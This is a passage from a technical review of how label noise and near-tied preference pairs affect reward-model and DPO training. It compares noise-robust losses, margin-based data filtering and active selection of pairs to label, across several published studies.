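At 20 per cent noise, the errors are concentrated near ties, but the win rate changes little at that level whatever the type of noise. At 40 per cent, where the win rate starts to fall steeply, clear pairs also get many wrong labels, so the noise is closer to uniform. By the linear calculation above, choice noise at 40 per cent should do about as much harm as uniform flips at 35 per cent. The five to ten runs per setting may have been too few to detect this difference. Neural networks also may not benefit from errors being concentrated near ties as a linear model would.

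Im and Li's theory also treats the two kinds of noise as nearly interchangeable. They prove that a model misorders almost no pairs as long as the flip rate stays below one half by a margin on the order of

((2 + γ)/γ) · √(log N / N),

where N is the number of labels and γ measures how tightly examples with the same preferred answer cluster in the model's internal representation. The two clusters must also point in sufficiently different directions. The factor (2 + γ)/γ is 2 for γ = 2 and 17 for γ = ⅛, so loosely clustered data need about 70 times as many labels to tolerate the same flip rate, ignoring the logarithm.

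The experiments tested this on statements about attitudes such as "willingness to make acausal trades", using Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average positive and negative examples of that attitude were 18.3 units apart, and accuracy held steady up to fairly high noise rates. For "desire to remove safety precautions", they were only 5.1 units apart, and accuracy declined at lower noise rates. An instruction-tuned version of the same model separated positive from negative examples better for both attitudes and was more robust to noise.

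The theorem applies to choice noise because it assumes data that cluster so tightly, in a representation with thousands of dimensions, that nearly all examples have about the same reward difference. Choice noise then causes errors at almost the same rate on every pair, just like flip noise. The result therefore doesn't cover a pool with many near-ties and many clear pairs. Poor separation also doesn't mean that people are indifferent, since, as Im and Li point out, they may have well-defined preferences that the model's representation fails to separate.

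B-Pref, the benchmark for simulated control tasks, simulates more rater behaviors than the ties, Bradley–Terry choices and random reversals described earlier. According to Gao and colleagues, one of its artificial raters skips pairs in which both options are poor, and a "myopic" one judges only by the last part of each option. The myopic rater can therefore be consistently wrong even on clear pairs. The rater that reports ties adds no random labels on close pairs. Gao and colleagues left out ties, skips and myopia because they considered them unrealistic for text. They also said that annotators usually can't report ties, though MultiPref and the study by Broukhim and colleagues both let people do so.

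Wu also reversed the labels on the 30 per cent of pairs with the lowest margins and, in a separate condition, on the 30 per cent with the highest. Reversing the low-margin pairs nearly destroyed the reward signal. The resulting model ordered 40 per cent of test pairs differently from the model trained on the original labels, compared with 23 per cent for the high-margin pairs and 20 per cent for uniform flips. Wu concludes that corrupting ambiguous pairs is far more damaging.

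This is weak evidence about honest labels on near-ties. Raters who are torn between two responses pick the worse one at most half the time, so at worst their labels carry no information. Wu reversed every label in the group, which teaches the opposite preference. The result is also surprising, because in a linear model with one feature and normally distributed differences, reversing the 30 per cent of pairs with the smallest differences would weaken the overall pull toward the correct preference by only 14 per cent. Reversing the 30 per cent with the largest differences would make the model learn the opposite preference.

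Wu's paper does not explain how the margins were measured, and the method matters a great deal. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), for example, reports that reversing the fifth of labels with the lowest preference strength improved a reward model. There, low strength identified labels that the study considers incorrect rather than pairs of similar quality.

Wu focuses on close pairs because people often don't notice when someone swaps their choice. Fifty participants chose between two responses and then justified their choice. In 200 trials, the page presented the rejected response as their choice, and they didn't object in 91 per cent of them. But the swap came after the choice, so it doesn't show that the original labels were wrong. The evidence that weak preferences are easier to swap comes from language models acting as judges, and Wu counted a model's preference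 as weak when it contradicted the human label.

### Losses that correct for noise

If the flip rate is known, a developer can change the training loss so that flips cancel out on average. Let m be the score of the response that the label favours minus the score of the other, and let ℓ(m) = −log σ(m) be the ordinary loss. The corrected loss c should satisfy

(1 − ε) · c(m) + ε · c(−m) = ℓ(m),

so that its average over correct and flipped labels equals the loss on the true label. The same must hold if the other response is the true winner:

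(1 − ε) · c(−m) + ε · c(m) = ℓ(−m).

Multiplying the first equation by 1 − ε and the second by ε, then subtracting, gives

c(m) = [(1 − ε) · ℓ(m) − ε · ℓ(−m)] / (1 − 2ε).

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents this formula as robust DPO and suggests that flip rates of 5 to 20 per cent cover most real annotation. Since ℓ(−m) = ℓ(m) + m, the formula simplifies to

c(m) = ℓ(m) − εm/(1 − 2ε).

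Every label therefore pulls the model towards the response it favours by the same extra amount. On a near-tie, the extra pulls in opposite directions cancel on average but make training noisier. With ε = 0.1, each label on an exact tie pulls 1.25 times as hard as before.

The correction can't distinguish a flip from an honest choice between near-ties, so it depends on the developer's estimate of ε. If a share p of the labels favours the first response, the corrected loss is lowest when σ(Δ) = (p − ε)/(1 − 2ε). Suppose nobody clicks the wrong box, but the developer sets ε to 0.336, the error rate in the scaling simulation. For any pair with a true difference above about 0.7, the formula then gives a probability above 1, so the loss keeps falling as the estimated difference grows.

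Symmetric losses don't require an estimate of ε. A loss is symmetric if ℓ(m) + ℓ(−m) is a constant K for every m. Its average under flips is

(1 − ε) · ℓ(m) + ε · ℓ(−m) = (1 − 2ε) · ℓ(m) + εK,

which is lowest at the same scores as without flips if ε is below one half. The sigmoid loss σ(−m) has this property, because σ(m) + σ(−m) = 1. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025), the paper behind the method SymPO, includes a test with images of handwritten digits. The reward of an image is its digit and preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, so a 7 should beat a 6 only 73 per cent of the time. The test then flips 10 to 40 per cent of the labels, which combines choice noise with flip noise.

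With enough labels, a symmetric loss can recover which of two nearly tied responses raters prefer, but not how strongly they prefer it. If raters split 60–40, the sigmoid loss, which is symmetric, treats the 40 per cent as flipped labels and keeps falling as the score difference Δ grows, just as it would if they split 99–1. This is acceptable for a developer who needs only the ranking, but not for one who uses the scores to train a language model.

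It is also possible to estimate how likely each individual label is to be correct, as the method RE-PO does. If raters make Bradley–Terry choices and then flip a share ε of them, the probability that a label was not flipped is

(1 − ε)σ(m) / [(1 − ε)σ(m) + εσ(−m)].

Training can then give the recorded label this weight and the opposite label the rest. The table shows, for ε = 0.1, how strongly one label shifts the scores in favour of the response it marks as better under each approach. A negative m means that the label contradicts the model.

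| m | Ordinary loss | Known-rate correction | Sigmoid loss | Confidence weighting | Confidence in the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 99% |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 96% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 90% |
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 77% |
| −3 | 0.95 | 1.08 | 0.05 | 0.26 | 31% |

Confidence weighting comes closest to separating mistakes from near-ties. It gives less weight to a label that contradicts a large score difference. When the scores are tied, however, the confidence is 1 − ε whichever response the label favours, so it cannot show whether the rater clicked the wrong box.

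However, the confidence is only as accurate as the model's current scores. If the model wrongly scores one response 3 points higher, it will discount the labels that could correct the error. It will also discount labels from a consistent minority. For example, if nine in ten raters are programmers who strongly prefer the one-line answer about sorting a list, the model will treat a beginner's honest preference for the full explanation as a wrong click.

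SelectiveRM, the method from *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, discards suspect labels. Optimal transport matches two collections with the smallest total mismatch, and a version that may leave some items unmatched can drop the labels that fit the model's predictions worst. If a label's mismatch rises with its disagreement with the model, the method discards clear contradictions before near-ties. But if it discards more labels than there are mistakes, it starts to remove genuine minority votes on close pairs. A pair with a 60–40 split that loses all its minority votes looks unanimous, and the reward model then overestimates the difference between the two responses.

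## Experiments that drop, keep or soften near-tied pairs

Developers who already have a labelled dataset can drop its near-tied pairs, keep them, or give them less influence in training. The experimental results conflict. Some teams report better models after removing low-margin pairs, while others report that a small subset of low-margin pairs makes the best training data.

A pair's margin is the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one, so it is negative when the scores contradict the label. Sorting pairs from lowest to highest margin puts these contradictions before the near-ties, so a "low-margin" pair can be either. The scores can come from human raters, an outside reward model, or the model in training, and a pair that is nearly tied under one of these may have a large margin under another.

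### Preference strength in HH-RLHF

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* trained ten reward models on the same HH-RLHF labels, each in a different order, and averaged the ten margins for each pair to get what it calls the preference strength. In one pair, with a strength of 0.003, a user wants help with a running routine, and the two responses ask "What kind of running are you interested in?" and "Sure, what kind of program are you looking for?" In another, with a strength of 9.16, one response refuses to give out a singer's home address and the other offers it. About a quarter of the pairs had a negative strength, even though the ten models had trained on those labels.

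The team then split the data into tenths by strength and trained a new reward model on each. Models trained on either of the two lowest tenths did worse than guessing on held-out pairs, and reversing the labels in those tenths made the models much better. Models trained on the next two tenths, with strengths around zero, were about 50 per cent accurate. The remaining tenths all produced useful models, but the best one did not come from the strongest tenth. Training loss on the strongest tenth fell quickly to zero, and the team thinks the model had picked up superficial patterns.

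These results would probably have been much the same even if the labels were sound, so they don't prove that the lowest fifth is mislabelled or that the next fifth is worthless. Suppose the ensemble had learned only that raters prefer longer responses. The lowest fifth would then consist of pairs in which the rater chose the shorter response. A model trained on those alone would learn that shorter is better and fail on held-out pairs in which raters mostly chose the longer one. Pairs with a strength near zero would have responses of equal length, which can't teach a model anything about length. They could still teach it about tone or accuracy once other pairs had taught it about length, but training on each tenth separately can't show that.

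A comparison with GPT-4 is better evidence, because GPT-4 did not learn from these labels. The team sorted held-out pairs by strength into groups of 500. GPT-4 agreed with the human label on 16 per cent of pairs in the lowest group, 54 per cent in the group near zero and 96 per cent in the highest. The group near zero therefore seems to contain near-ties, or at least pairs on which GPT-4 and the raters agree little more often than chance. The lowest group does not seem to contain near-ties, because random labels on near-ties would match GPT-4 about half the time.

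Labels in the lowest group may, however, reflect choice noise rather than mistaken clicks. Under the Bradley–Terry model, raters choose the worse response 12 per cent of the time when Δ = 2, and an accurate ensemble would give each of those labels a strength of −2. In the scaling simulation described earlier, choice noise alone made a third of the labels favour the worse response, so it could account for the quarter with negative strength here. Reversing such labels makes a pair that raters would split 88–12 look unanimous, which inflates its estimated reward difference.

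The benefit of reversing labels also depends on who judges it. On held-out labels from people, the ordinary loss did better than the versions with reversed or softened labels, although its accuracy peaked after about 4,500 steps and then declined. The corrected versions were steadier and did better overall once the team added test sets that used GPT-4's labels. The team concludes that the ordinary model had overfitted to noise. That may be right, but the same result would appear if GPT-4 and the ensemble shared preferences that some raters did not. When the team trained a language model with each reward model, GPT-4 judged the answers from those trained with the corrected versions to be much better on 100 prompts that invited harmful answers, and better by a smaller margin on 100 ordinary requests.

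### Soft labels, label smoothing and adaptive margins

A soft label is a target between 0 and 1, used instead of a definite winner. If 60 of 100 raters prefer the first response, a soft label of 0.6 has the same average loss as the 100 separate labels. Training on it therefore gives the same scores and preserves how close the pair is.

Label smoothing softens labels without looking at any votes. With a smoothing parameter α and a margin m, the loss is

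−(1 − α) · log σ(m) − α · log σ(−m).

For a pair with one label, this loss is lowest at m = log((1 − α)/α), which is 2.2 for α = 0.1, so moving the scores further apart than that no longer lowers the loss. Smoothing has the same average effect as flipping a share α of the labels at random, but it adds no randomness. It therefore does the opposite of the noise-corrected losses. It shrinks large score differences a great deal, but with α = 0.1 the difference for a 60–40 pair falls only from 0.41 to 0.32.

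In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, label smoothing improved the reward model trained on the tenth of pairs with the highest preference strength, because the loss could no longer fall to zero. It also reduced the harm from the tenth with the lowest preference strength. It had almost no effect on the fourth tenth from the bottom, where the responses were nearly tied.

An adaptive margin instead asks the model to separate the responses by more when the preference is strong. If μ is the preference strength, the loss becomes

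−log σ(m − μ).

The paper's printed formula puts the margin outside σ, where it would be a constant and wouldn't affect training. This is probably a mistake, and the margin should be inside. When the two responses have equal scores, an ordinary label (m = 0) gives a gradient of 0.5 on the score difference. With μ = 3 the gradient is 0.95, and with μ = 0.003 it stays at about 0.5. One of the paper's examples of an incorrect preference has a strength of −5.86, which would give a gradient of only 0.003, so the label would have practically no effect. In the experiments, however, training with the margin alone overfitted in much the same way as training with the ordinary loss. Perhaps the team did not use the negative strengths unchanged.

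The team recommends adaptive margins for nearly all preference data, since they improved accuracy almost everywhere and gave a slight improvement even on near-ties. But they distort the sizes of reward differences. If a share p of raters prefers the first response, and μ is the ensemble's estimate of the difference in its favour, the loss is lowest at

Δ = μ + log(p/(1 − p)).

If the ensemble is accurate, μ already equals the second term, and the estimated difference doubles. A 60–40 pair then looks like 69–31, and an 88–12 pair like 98–2. Scores like these would push a language model too hard towards responses the reward model rates highly.

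### Reward models trained on a tenth of the data

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend the opposite selection. They rank pairs with a language model that has already gone through preference training. Such a model contains an implicit reward, because preference training raises the probability of better responses. If π is the trained model's probability of a response, π₀ the original model's, and τ the weight on the penalty for drift, the implicit reward is

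τ · log(π/π₀).

Qi and colleagues rank pairs by the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, and keep the tenth with the smallest gaps. They describe these as boundary cases where the model is unsure, but according to a footnote they rank by the signed gap, not its absolute value. If the ranking model gives the rejected response the higher implicit reward in more than 10 per cent of pairs, the selected tenth contains only such pairs and no near-ties.

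The table shows the average accuracy on RewardBench of reward models with 2 billion parameters.

| Dataset | Smallest-gap tenth | Random tenth | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 70.6% | 68.8% | 70.1% |
| Skywork | 75.9% | 71.9% | 78.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.3% | 70.2% | 73.9% |
| RLHFlow | 75.2% | 73.9% | 75.6% |
| HH-RLHF | 70.5% | 68.0% | 71.1% |

The selected tenth beat a random tenth overall on every dataset, by 1.3 to 4.0 points, but it beat the full data overall only on SHP. Qi and colleagues state that their method surpasses full-data training in over 67.5 per cent of cases, but in their results for reward models on the four main datasets, it does so in 11 of 20 cases, counting the totals and each category of test question. The selection was weakest on reasoning questions. On Skywork, accuracy on these fell from 83.5 per cent with all pairs to 61.4 per cent with the selected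 tenth, slightly below the random tenth.

The advice to keep 10 to 15 per cent of the data comes from SHP alone. Accuracy was 62.8 per cent with 5 per cent of the pairs, 71.1 with 15 per cent, 69.8 with 30 per cent and 70.1 with all of them. From 10 per cent upwards, the results differ by at most 1.3 points, which may only reflect variation between training runs. SHP has 385,000 pairs, so even a tenth of it is a large dataset.

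On HH-RLHF, a model trained on the tenth of pairs that the ensemble ranked lowest did worse than guessing, while one trained on the tenth ranked lowest by implicit reward reached 70.5 per cent. The tests differ, but if most labels in the latter group were wrong, the second model should have done badly too. More likely, the two rankings pick out different pairs. The ensemble had trained on the labels it scored, so a negative strength meant that a label went against most similar labels in the dataset. The implicit reward reflects the earlier training of a different model, and it also depends on length because it is summed over every word.

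Length explains part of the gain. The selected responses in Skywork were longer than average, and selecting the longest tenth of pairs gave 73.0 per cent, compared with 71.9 for a random tenth and 75.9 for the tenth with the smallest gaps. Dividing each implicit reward by the response's length lowered that last result to 74.2 per cent.

The theoretical argument for choosing pairs with small gaps is weaker than the results. Qi and colleagues argue that small gaps provide a stronger learning signal because a label changes a model less when the model's scores already agree with it. But this reasoning applies to the gap in the model being trained, and they measure the gap in another model. A label that a rater picked at random also changes the model as much as one that reflects a real preference, so a large change doesn't mean the label was informative.

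### Language models trained with DPO

Most experiments on filtering use DPO, which applies the Bradley–Terry loss to the language model's implicit reward. They measure the quality of the model's responses instead of the accuracy of a reward model. A common test is AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge compares the model's responses to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4 Turbo. Its length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's preference for long answers.

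Near-ties can harm DPO in a way that they don't harm reward models. The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two implicit rewards, so lowering the log-probability of the chosen response by 2 and that of the rejected one by 3 reduces the loss as much as raising the chosen one by 1. When the two responses are almost the same text, making the rejected one less likely tends to make the chosen one less likely too. Reward models don't have this problem because lowering both scores by the same amount doesn't affect how they compare responses.

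Pang and colleagues tested the effect of close pairs by dividing UltraFeedback into three groups according to the gap between the scores language models had given the two responses in each pair. They trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each group. Win rates were highest for the widest gaps and lowest for the narrowest. The models also learned more slowly to separate chosen from rejected responses when the pairs were close.

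Pang and colleagues then tried to use the pairs with a gap below 0.5. Their method, MixDPO, first applies DPO to the clearer pairs, from easiest to hardest. It then trains the model to imitate the chosen response in each close pair and ignores the rejected one. A random label does little harm in this step when the two responses are equally good, but if both are poor, the model learns to write poor responses. They report that MixDPO beats DPO on three benchmarks, with the largest gains in length-controlled win rate. They also credit the imitation step with curbing overly long answers, so some of the gain may come from imitation itself. Running the same step on randomly selected pairs would show how much the close pairs contribute.

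*Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) treats the preference pairs that a model fails to learn as difficult. Its team, Gao, Li and colleagues, is different from Gao, Alon and Metzler, who compared types of noise. Gao, Li and colleagues split the dataset in half at random, trained a model with DPO on each half, and measured its loss on the other half. They did this three times, so every pair had three losses from models that weren't trained on it. Since the loss falls steadily as the margin rises, this ranking again puts contradictions at the difficult end and near-ties before them.

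Their method, Selective DPO, trains only on the easiest pairs. On UltraFeedback it kept half of the data.

| Model and method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, DPO on all pairs | 15.1% | 10.4% |
| Mistral-7B, Selective DPO | 27.1% | 17.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, DPO on all pairs | 18.2% | 15.9% |
| Llama-3-8B, Selective DPO | 24.9% | 24.1% |

The team chose to keep the easier half of the pairs after an experiment on the AlpacaEval 2 prompts. That choice favours their method on AlpacaEval 2, but the method also made substantial gains on Arena-Hard. Most of the benefit came from leaving out the difficult pairs, since training on the easy ones in random order worked about as well as training on them from easiest to most difficult.

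Gao and colleagues argue that difficult pairs exceed the model's capacity and are not simply mislabelled. Reversing the labels of the most difficult 40 per cent did not help. Reversal did help in the ensemble study, but that study reversed only a fifth of the labels, and the labels in the next fifth were close to random. Both results could hold. Reversing labels on near-ties achieves nothing and reversing correct labels does harm, so the benefit of correcting the worst pairs could disappear in the larger group.

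Their better evidence comes from Qwen-2.5 models of three sizes, trained on a smaller dataset of about 7,000 pairs. The best share of the data to use was 64 per cent for the model with 3 billion parameters, 71 per cent for 7 billion and 81 per cent for 14 billion. Whether a label is correct doesn't depend on the size of the model, so this suggests that some of the pairs that hurt the small model had correct labels. Another possible explanation is that larger models tolerate more errors. The team did find probable mistakes at the very end of the ranking. In one pair, the prompt asks for punctuation in a short line about a ferry trip. The chosen response adds a long description of the route, while the rejected one only punctuates the line.

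Qi and colleagues also trained with DPO on their smallest-gap tenth of the data, which beat the full data in seven of eight comparisons. A random tenth also beat the full data in four of the eight, so some of the gain came from training on less data. They also tested Selective DPO, whose length-controlled win rate was never higher than that of a random tenth. This isn't a fair test of the method, because keeping only a tenth leaves only the simplest pairs, and Gao and colleagues had themselves found that keeping too few pairs gives poor results.

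In *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) compare two kinds of margin. The explicit margin is the difference between the scores that an outside reward model, ArmoRM, gives the two responses in a pair. The implicit margin is computed from the language model they are about to train. DPO's implicit reward is zero for every response before training, because the model to be trained is still identical to the original. They therefore use the implicit reward from SimPO, a variant of DPO, which is the average log-probability per token times a constant.

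Earlier work had recommended large explicit margins and small implicit ones. The two rules often disagree, since a pair can have a large margin or a small one on both measures. Huang and colleagues combine them in a single score,

|explicit margin| − |implicit margin|,

which is highest when the reward model sees a clear difference and the language model does not yet see one. They trained on the top 40 per cent of pairs, about 24,000. Compared with a random 40 per cent, the length-controlled win rate rose by 2.5 points for Llama-3-8B and 6.2 for Gemma-2-9B, and the Arena-Hard win rate rose by 4.7 and 7.1. Each margin also beat random selection by itself, though by less than the combined score.

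The absolute values keep pairs on which the two models contradict each other out of the selection. In one pair, ArmoRM scored a wrong answer 6.2 points above the correct one, while the language model scored the correct one 5.5 points higher. Without absolute values, the pair's score would be 6.2 + 5.5 = 11.7, nearly seven times the average, and the wrong label would be used in training. With them, the score is 6.2 − 5.5 = 0.7, below the average of about 1.3. GPT-4's judgments matched the labels more often when pairs were selected with absolute values than without them.

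### Whose margin is small

The table sorts the results by the source of the margin.

| Study | Source of the margin | Can the margin be negative? | Better pairs | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* | Ten reward models trained on the same labels | Yes | Large margins, but not only the largest | Reward model |
| Qi and colleagues | An outside language model | Yes | Small or negative | Reward model and DPO |
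| Pang and colleagues | Language models that scored the responses | No | Large | DPO |
| Huang and colleagues | The reward model that supplied the labels | No | Large | SimPO and DPO |
| Huang and colleagues | The model to be trained, before training | No | Small | SimPO and DPO |
| Gao and colleagues | The model to be trained, after training on other pairs | Yes | Large | DPO |

Pang and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both find that DPO works better when the label source sees a clear difference. Huang and colleagues prefer small margins in the language model and Gao and colleagues prefer large ones, but they measure at different times, which explains much of the conflict. A margin near zero before training means that the model hasn't learned the preference yet. If the margin is still near zero or negative after training on half the dataset, training on similar pairs did not help, either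 because the model can't grasp the difference or because the label is wrong or unusual. Both teams would keep a pair whose margin is small before training and large afterwards.

The disagreement between Gao and colleagues and Qi and colleagues is unresolved. Both ranked pairs by the signed margin of a model that had finished preference training, but they kept opposite ends of the ranking. They used different ranking models, kept different shares of the data and mostly trained different models, and any of these differences could explain the disagreement.

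Little of this evidence involves human near-ties, because only the results on HH-RLHF and SHP use human choices. The labels in UltraFeedback and in Huang and colleagues' data come from language models or reward models. The response with the higher score is labeled as preferred however small the difference, so a small margin in these datasets doesn't make the label random.

A pair from Gao and colleagues' appendix is clear to raters but hard for the model. The prompt asks for the sum of 62,944,725 and 438,869,736,559,012, with no commentary. The chosen response gives the correct answer, 438,869,799,503,737, as a bare equation, while the rejected one gives a wrong total in a full sentence. Any rater with a calculator would choose the first, so the label is reliable and a second rater would add nothing. For Mistral-7B, however, the pair was at about the 60th percentile of difficulty, where performance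 began to decline. Suppose the model's margin on this pair is zero, so that it predicts a 50–50 split. If it can't add such large numbers, it can learn from the label only that raters like bare equations, though a larger model might learn something about arithmetic.

Dropping such pairs can hurt performance. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, Mistral-7B scored 30.4 per cent after ordinary DPO and 14.5 per cent after Selective DPO on the easier half of UltraFeedback. Keeping 60 per cent of the pairs raised the score to 28.6 per cent. The team attributes the drop partly to missing mathematical examples and to correct answers in the wrong format.

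A pair can be near-tied for raters even when the model strongly favours one reply. For example, two replies to a request for travel advice might be equally good, but one has 300 word fragments and the other 100. If earlier training has raised the log-probability of each fragment by 0.1 on average, and τ is 0.1, the implicit rewards are 0.1 × 30 = 3 and 0.1 × 10 = 1. The difference of 2 means that the model predicts an 88 per cent chance that a rater will choose the longer reply, although raters choose it half the time.

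Of 100 such pairs, about 50 have labels that favour the longer reply, with a loss of 0.13 each, and the rest have labels that favour the shorter reply, with a loss of 2.13 each. If a developer drops the pairs with the highest loss, the remaining labels all favour the longer reply, even though the raters were indifferent. This may be one reason why Selective DPO tends to produce longer responses, a limitation that Gao and colleagues attribute to possible bias in the data. Selecting the smallest signed gaps would instead keep the labels that favour the shorter reply and train the model to score shorter replies higher. A rule that uses the absolute margin keeps or drops all 100 pairs together, so it doesn't change the share of votes for either reply.

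## Tests of algorithms that choose which pairs to label

Developers who filter a labelled dataset by margin can mistake a pair whose label contradicts the scores for a near-tie. An algorithm that selects pairs before they are labelled avoids this problem, but it has to predict from the responses alone how much a label would improve the reward model. In most experiments, rules that also consider how the two responses differ work better than simply picking the pairs with the closest scores.

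### A selection round

Shen and colleagues start each round by drawing 500 prompts at random, each with ten responses from a language model. Each prompt's responses form 45 pairs, and they keep a random 20,000 of the resulting 22,500. The current reward model predicts a preference for every remaining pair, and a scoring rule selects the 125 to 1,000 pairs that score highest. The rater labels these pairs, and the reward model is retrained before the next round. The reward model is a small network that takes embeddings as input, which are lists of numbers a larger model produces to summarise each prompt and response. Retraining it on 10,000 labels takes only a few minutes.

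Finding the best set of 500 pairs among 20,000 would take too long, so Shen and colleagues use an approximation. For a D-optimal design, they calculate how fast the determinant of the pool's information matrix M would grow if a pair counted slightly more, and select the pairs with the fastest growth. For a pair with feature difference x and predicted probability p, this rate is proportional to

p(1 − p) · xᵀM⁻¹x.

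Two nearly identical pairs get nearly identical scores, so a batch may contain both, even though the second label adds little. This may be one reason smaller batches gave better results with D-optimal designs.

*ACTIVEDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2026) avoids such duplicates by updating its matrix after adding each pair to a batch. It trains a language model directly with DPO and generates new responses every round, so that people judge the current model's output.

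### Scoring rules compared on three pairs

Suppose the developer of the email assistant estimates the weights for warmth and brevity at 1 each, with independent standard errors of 0.5. Three pairs of drafts are waiting for labels. In pair A, the drafts are nearly identical, with one 0.1 points warmer and the other 0.1 points briefer. In pair B, one draft is 2 points warmer and the other is 1.8 points briefer. In pair C, one draft is both 2 points warmer and 2 points briefer.

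The estimated reward difference is Δ̂, p̂ is σ(Δ̂), and s is the standard error of Δ̂. Here, s is half the length of the feature difference, and the values of Δ̂ are 0, 0.2 and 4.

| Rule | Score | A | B | C | Selects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | −p̂ log₂ p̂ − (1 − p̂) log₂(1 − p̂) | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.13 | A |
| Maximum difference | \|Δ̂\| | 0 | 0.2 | 4 | C |
| D-optimal design | growth of the determinant, p̂(1 − p̂)s² | 0.1% | 45% | 3.5% | B |
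| Confidence width | 2s | 0.14 | 2.69 | 2.83 | C |
| Width minus margin | 2s − \|Δ̂\| | 0.14 | 2.49 | −1.17 | B |
| Information gain | entropy of the average prediction minus average entropy | 0.001 | 0.21 | 0.05 | B |

Entropy selection is the same as uncertainty sampling when there are two options. It selects the near-copies. Their label is the hardest to predict, but collecting it would barely improve the estimated weights. Maximum difference selects C, although the model already predicts the label with 98 per cent confidence. Shen and colleagues see a use for this rule when the aim is to find very good responses.

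Confidence width also selects C, by a small margin, because it depends only on how uncertain Δ̂ is, not on the predicted preference. Lin and colleagues use a similar width, computed from the language model's gradients instead of features. Longer texts tend to have smaller gradients, which would bias the selection towards short responses, so they first scale all gradients to the same norm. They report better results than existing methods across several models and datasets.

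The three rules that select B all combine uncertainty about the weights with the predicted preference. Zhao and Jun's simpler rule uses width minus margin as its score.

Estimating information gain requires many plausible reward models, and training each one separately takes a lot of computation. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) instead keep one network and track uncertainty in a small set of directions in which its parameters can vary. A Kalman filter, a standard method for updating an estimate as data arrive, revises that uncertainty after each label. They can then sample as many reward models as they need. They report that, on simulated control tasks, the method learns from labels at least as efficiently as other Bayesian approaches and runs much faster.

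### Gold reward models as raters

Shen and colleagues compared eight rules for choosing pairs, using three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and the helpful and harmless parts of HH-RLHF. A gold reward model labeled the pairs in place of raters. They measured how well each trained reward model ranked 500 responses to each test prompt, and how good its top choice was according to the gold model.

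Two versions of the D-optimal design did best on both measures and varied less between runs than the other rules. One version is based only on the new batch, while the other also includes the information in earlier labels. Entropy selection was less accurate and less stable. A small simulation with two features may explain the difference. In it, entropy selection picked pairs with similar rewards, much as random selection did, while the D-optimal design compared many different points with a few shared reference points.

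Every rule did better when the team also allowed comparisons between responses to different prompts, and entropy selection improved the most. One explanation is that two responses to the same prompt often have similar rewards because they are similar texts, like the near-copies in pair A. Responses to different prompts can have similar rewards and still differ in many features, as in pair B.

Such comparisons may be much harder for people than for a gold model, which has already scored every response and can compare a poem with an answer about taxes as easily as two poems. A person would have to decide what it means for a poem to be better than an answer about taxes, and the labels might be noisy enough to cancel the benefit.

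The paper's main text doesn't specify how the gold scores became labels. If the response with the higher score always won, even the closest pair would have a perfectly reliable label. That would be ideal for selecting near-ties and would make the poor results of entropy selection more striking. If the labels were instead random draws with Bradley–Terry probabilities, the test included choice noise. Neither procedure simulates a rater who clicks the wrong box on a clear pair or fails to notice a small difference.

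### Human labels from an existing dataset

Zhao and Jun tested width minus margin on HH-RLHF. They used a fixed language model to compute the features and trained only the final linear layer. In each round, an algorithm selected 50 pairs and received the labels already in the dataset. They repeated the experiment 50 times, each with a new random split into training and test pairs.

Uncertainty sampling started slowly but eventually predicted held-out labels about as well as width minus margin. The D-optimal design started well and then improved little. Zhao and Jun's rule did well throughout, which makes sense because it combines interval width with estimated margin. Early on, most intervals are wide, so the rule favours pairs that reduce overall uncertainty. Later, the intervals are narrower and the estimated margins matter more.

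Zhao and Jun say the D-optimal design finishes slowly because it doesn't use the collected labels. But their formula for the design includes p̂(1 − p̂), which depends on those labels. Their explanation may still be nearly right if the estimated differences were small, because p̂(1 − p̂) falls only from 0.25 to 0.20 as Δ̂ rises from 0 to 1. A D-optimal design also ignores whether a pair's order is already settled.

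Accuracy on held-out labels is a poor test of whether a model has learned to order near-ties. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a model that correctly orders every pair with Δ = 0.1 scores only 5 percentage points higher on those pairs than one that orders them all wrongly.

Selective sampling, one of the five rules that Zhao and Jun used for comparison, also had an unusual advantage, because its choices depended on labels that should not yet have been available. Zhao and Jun computed each feature difference as the chosen response minus the rejected one, so a positive Δ always agreed with the label. The other rules give the same score when the two responses swap places, but selective sampling does not. It selects pairs whose lower confidence bound falls below a threshold, so it favours pairs on which the model's prediction disagrees with the label.

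The team also had each reward model pick the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts, and two larger reward models judged the picks. Zhao and Jun's rule did better on average than all five alternatives with either judge and at all three labelling budgets. Its advantage was largest over selective sampling, even though selective sampling had extra information, and smaller over the D-optimal design. Some confidence intervals included zero, so chance could explain some of the individual differences.

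They report these results as relative improvements, which can look large when the underlying gains are small. Suppose a randomly chosen response scores 1.00 on average, a pick by the comparison model 1.20 and a pick by Zhao and Jun's model 1.22. The reported improvement is then 0.02/0.20, or 10 per cent.

### A pool in which near-ties look alike

Zhao and Jun designed a synthetic pool of pairs to show how uncertainty sampling can fail. It contains 60 easy pairs with reward differences between 0.61 and 1, and 40 hard pairs with reward differences between about 0.045 and 0.09. The easy pairs differ in many directions across 15 features. The hard pairs have short feature differences that combine the direction of the true weights with one other direction, which is the same for every hard pair.

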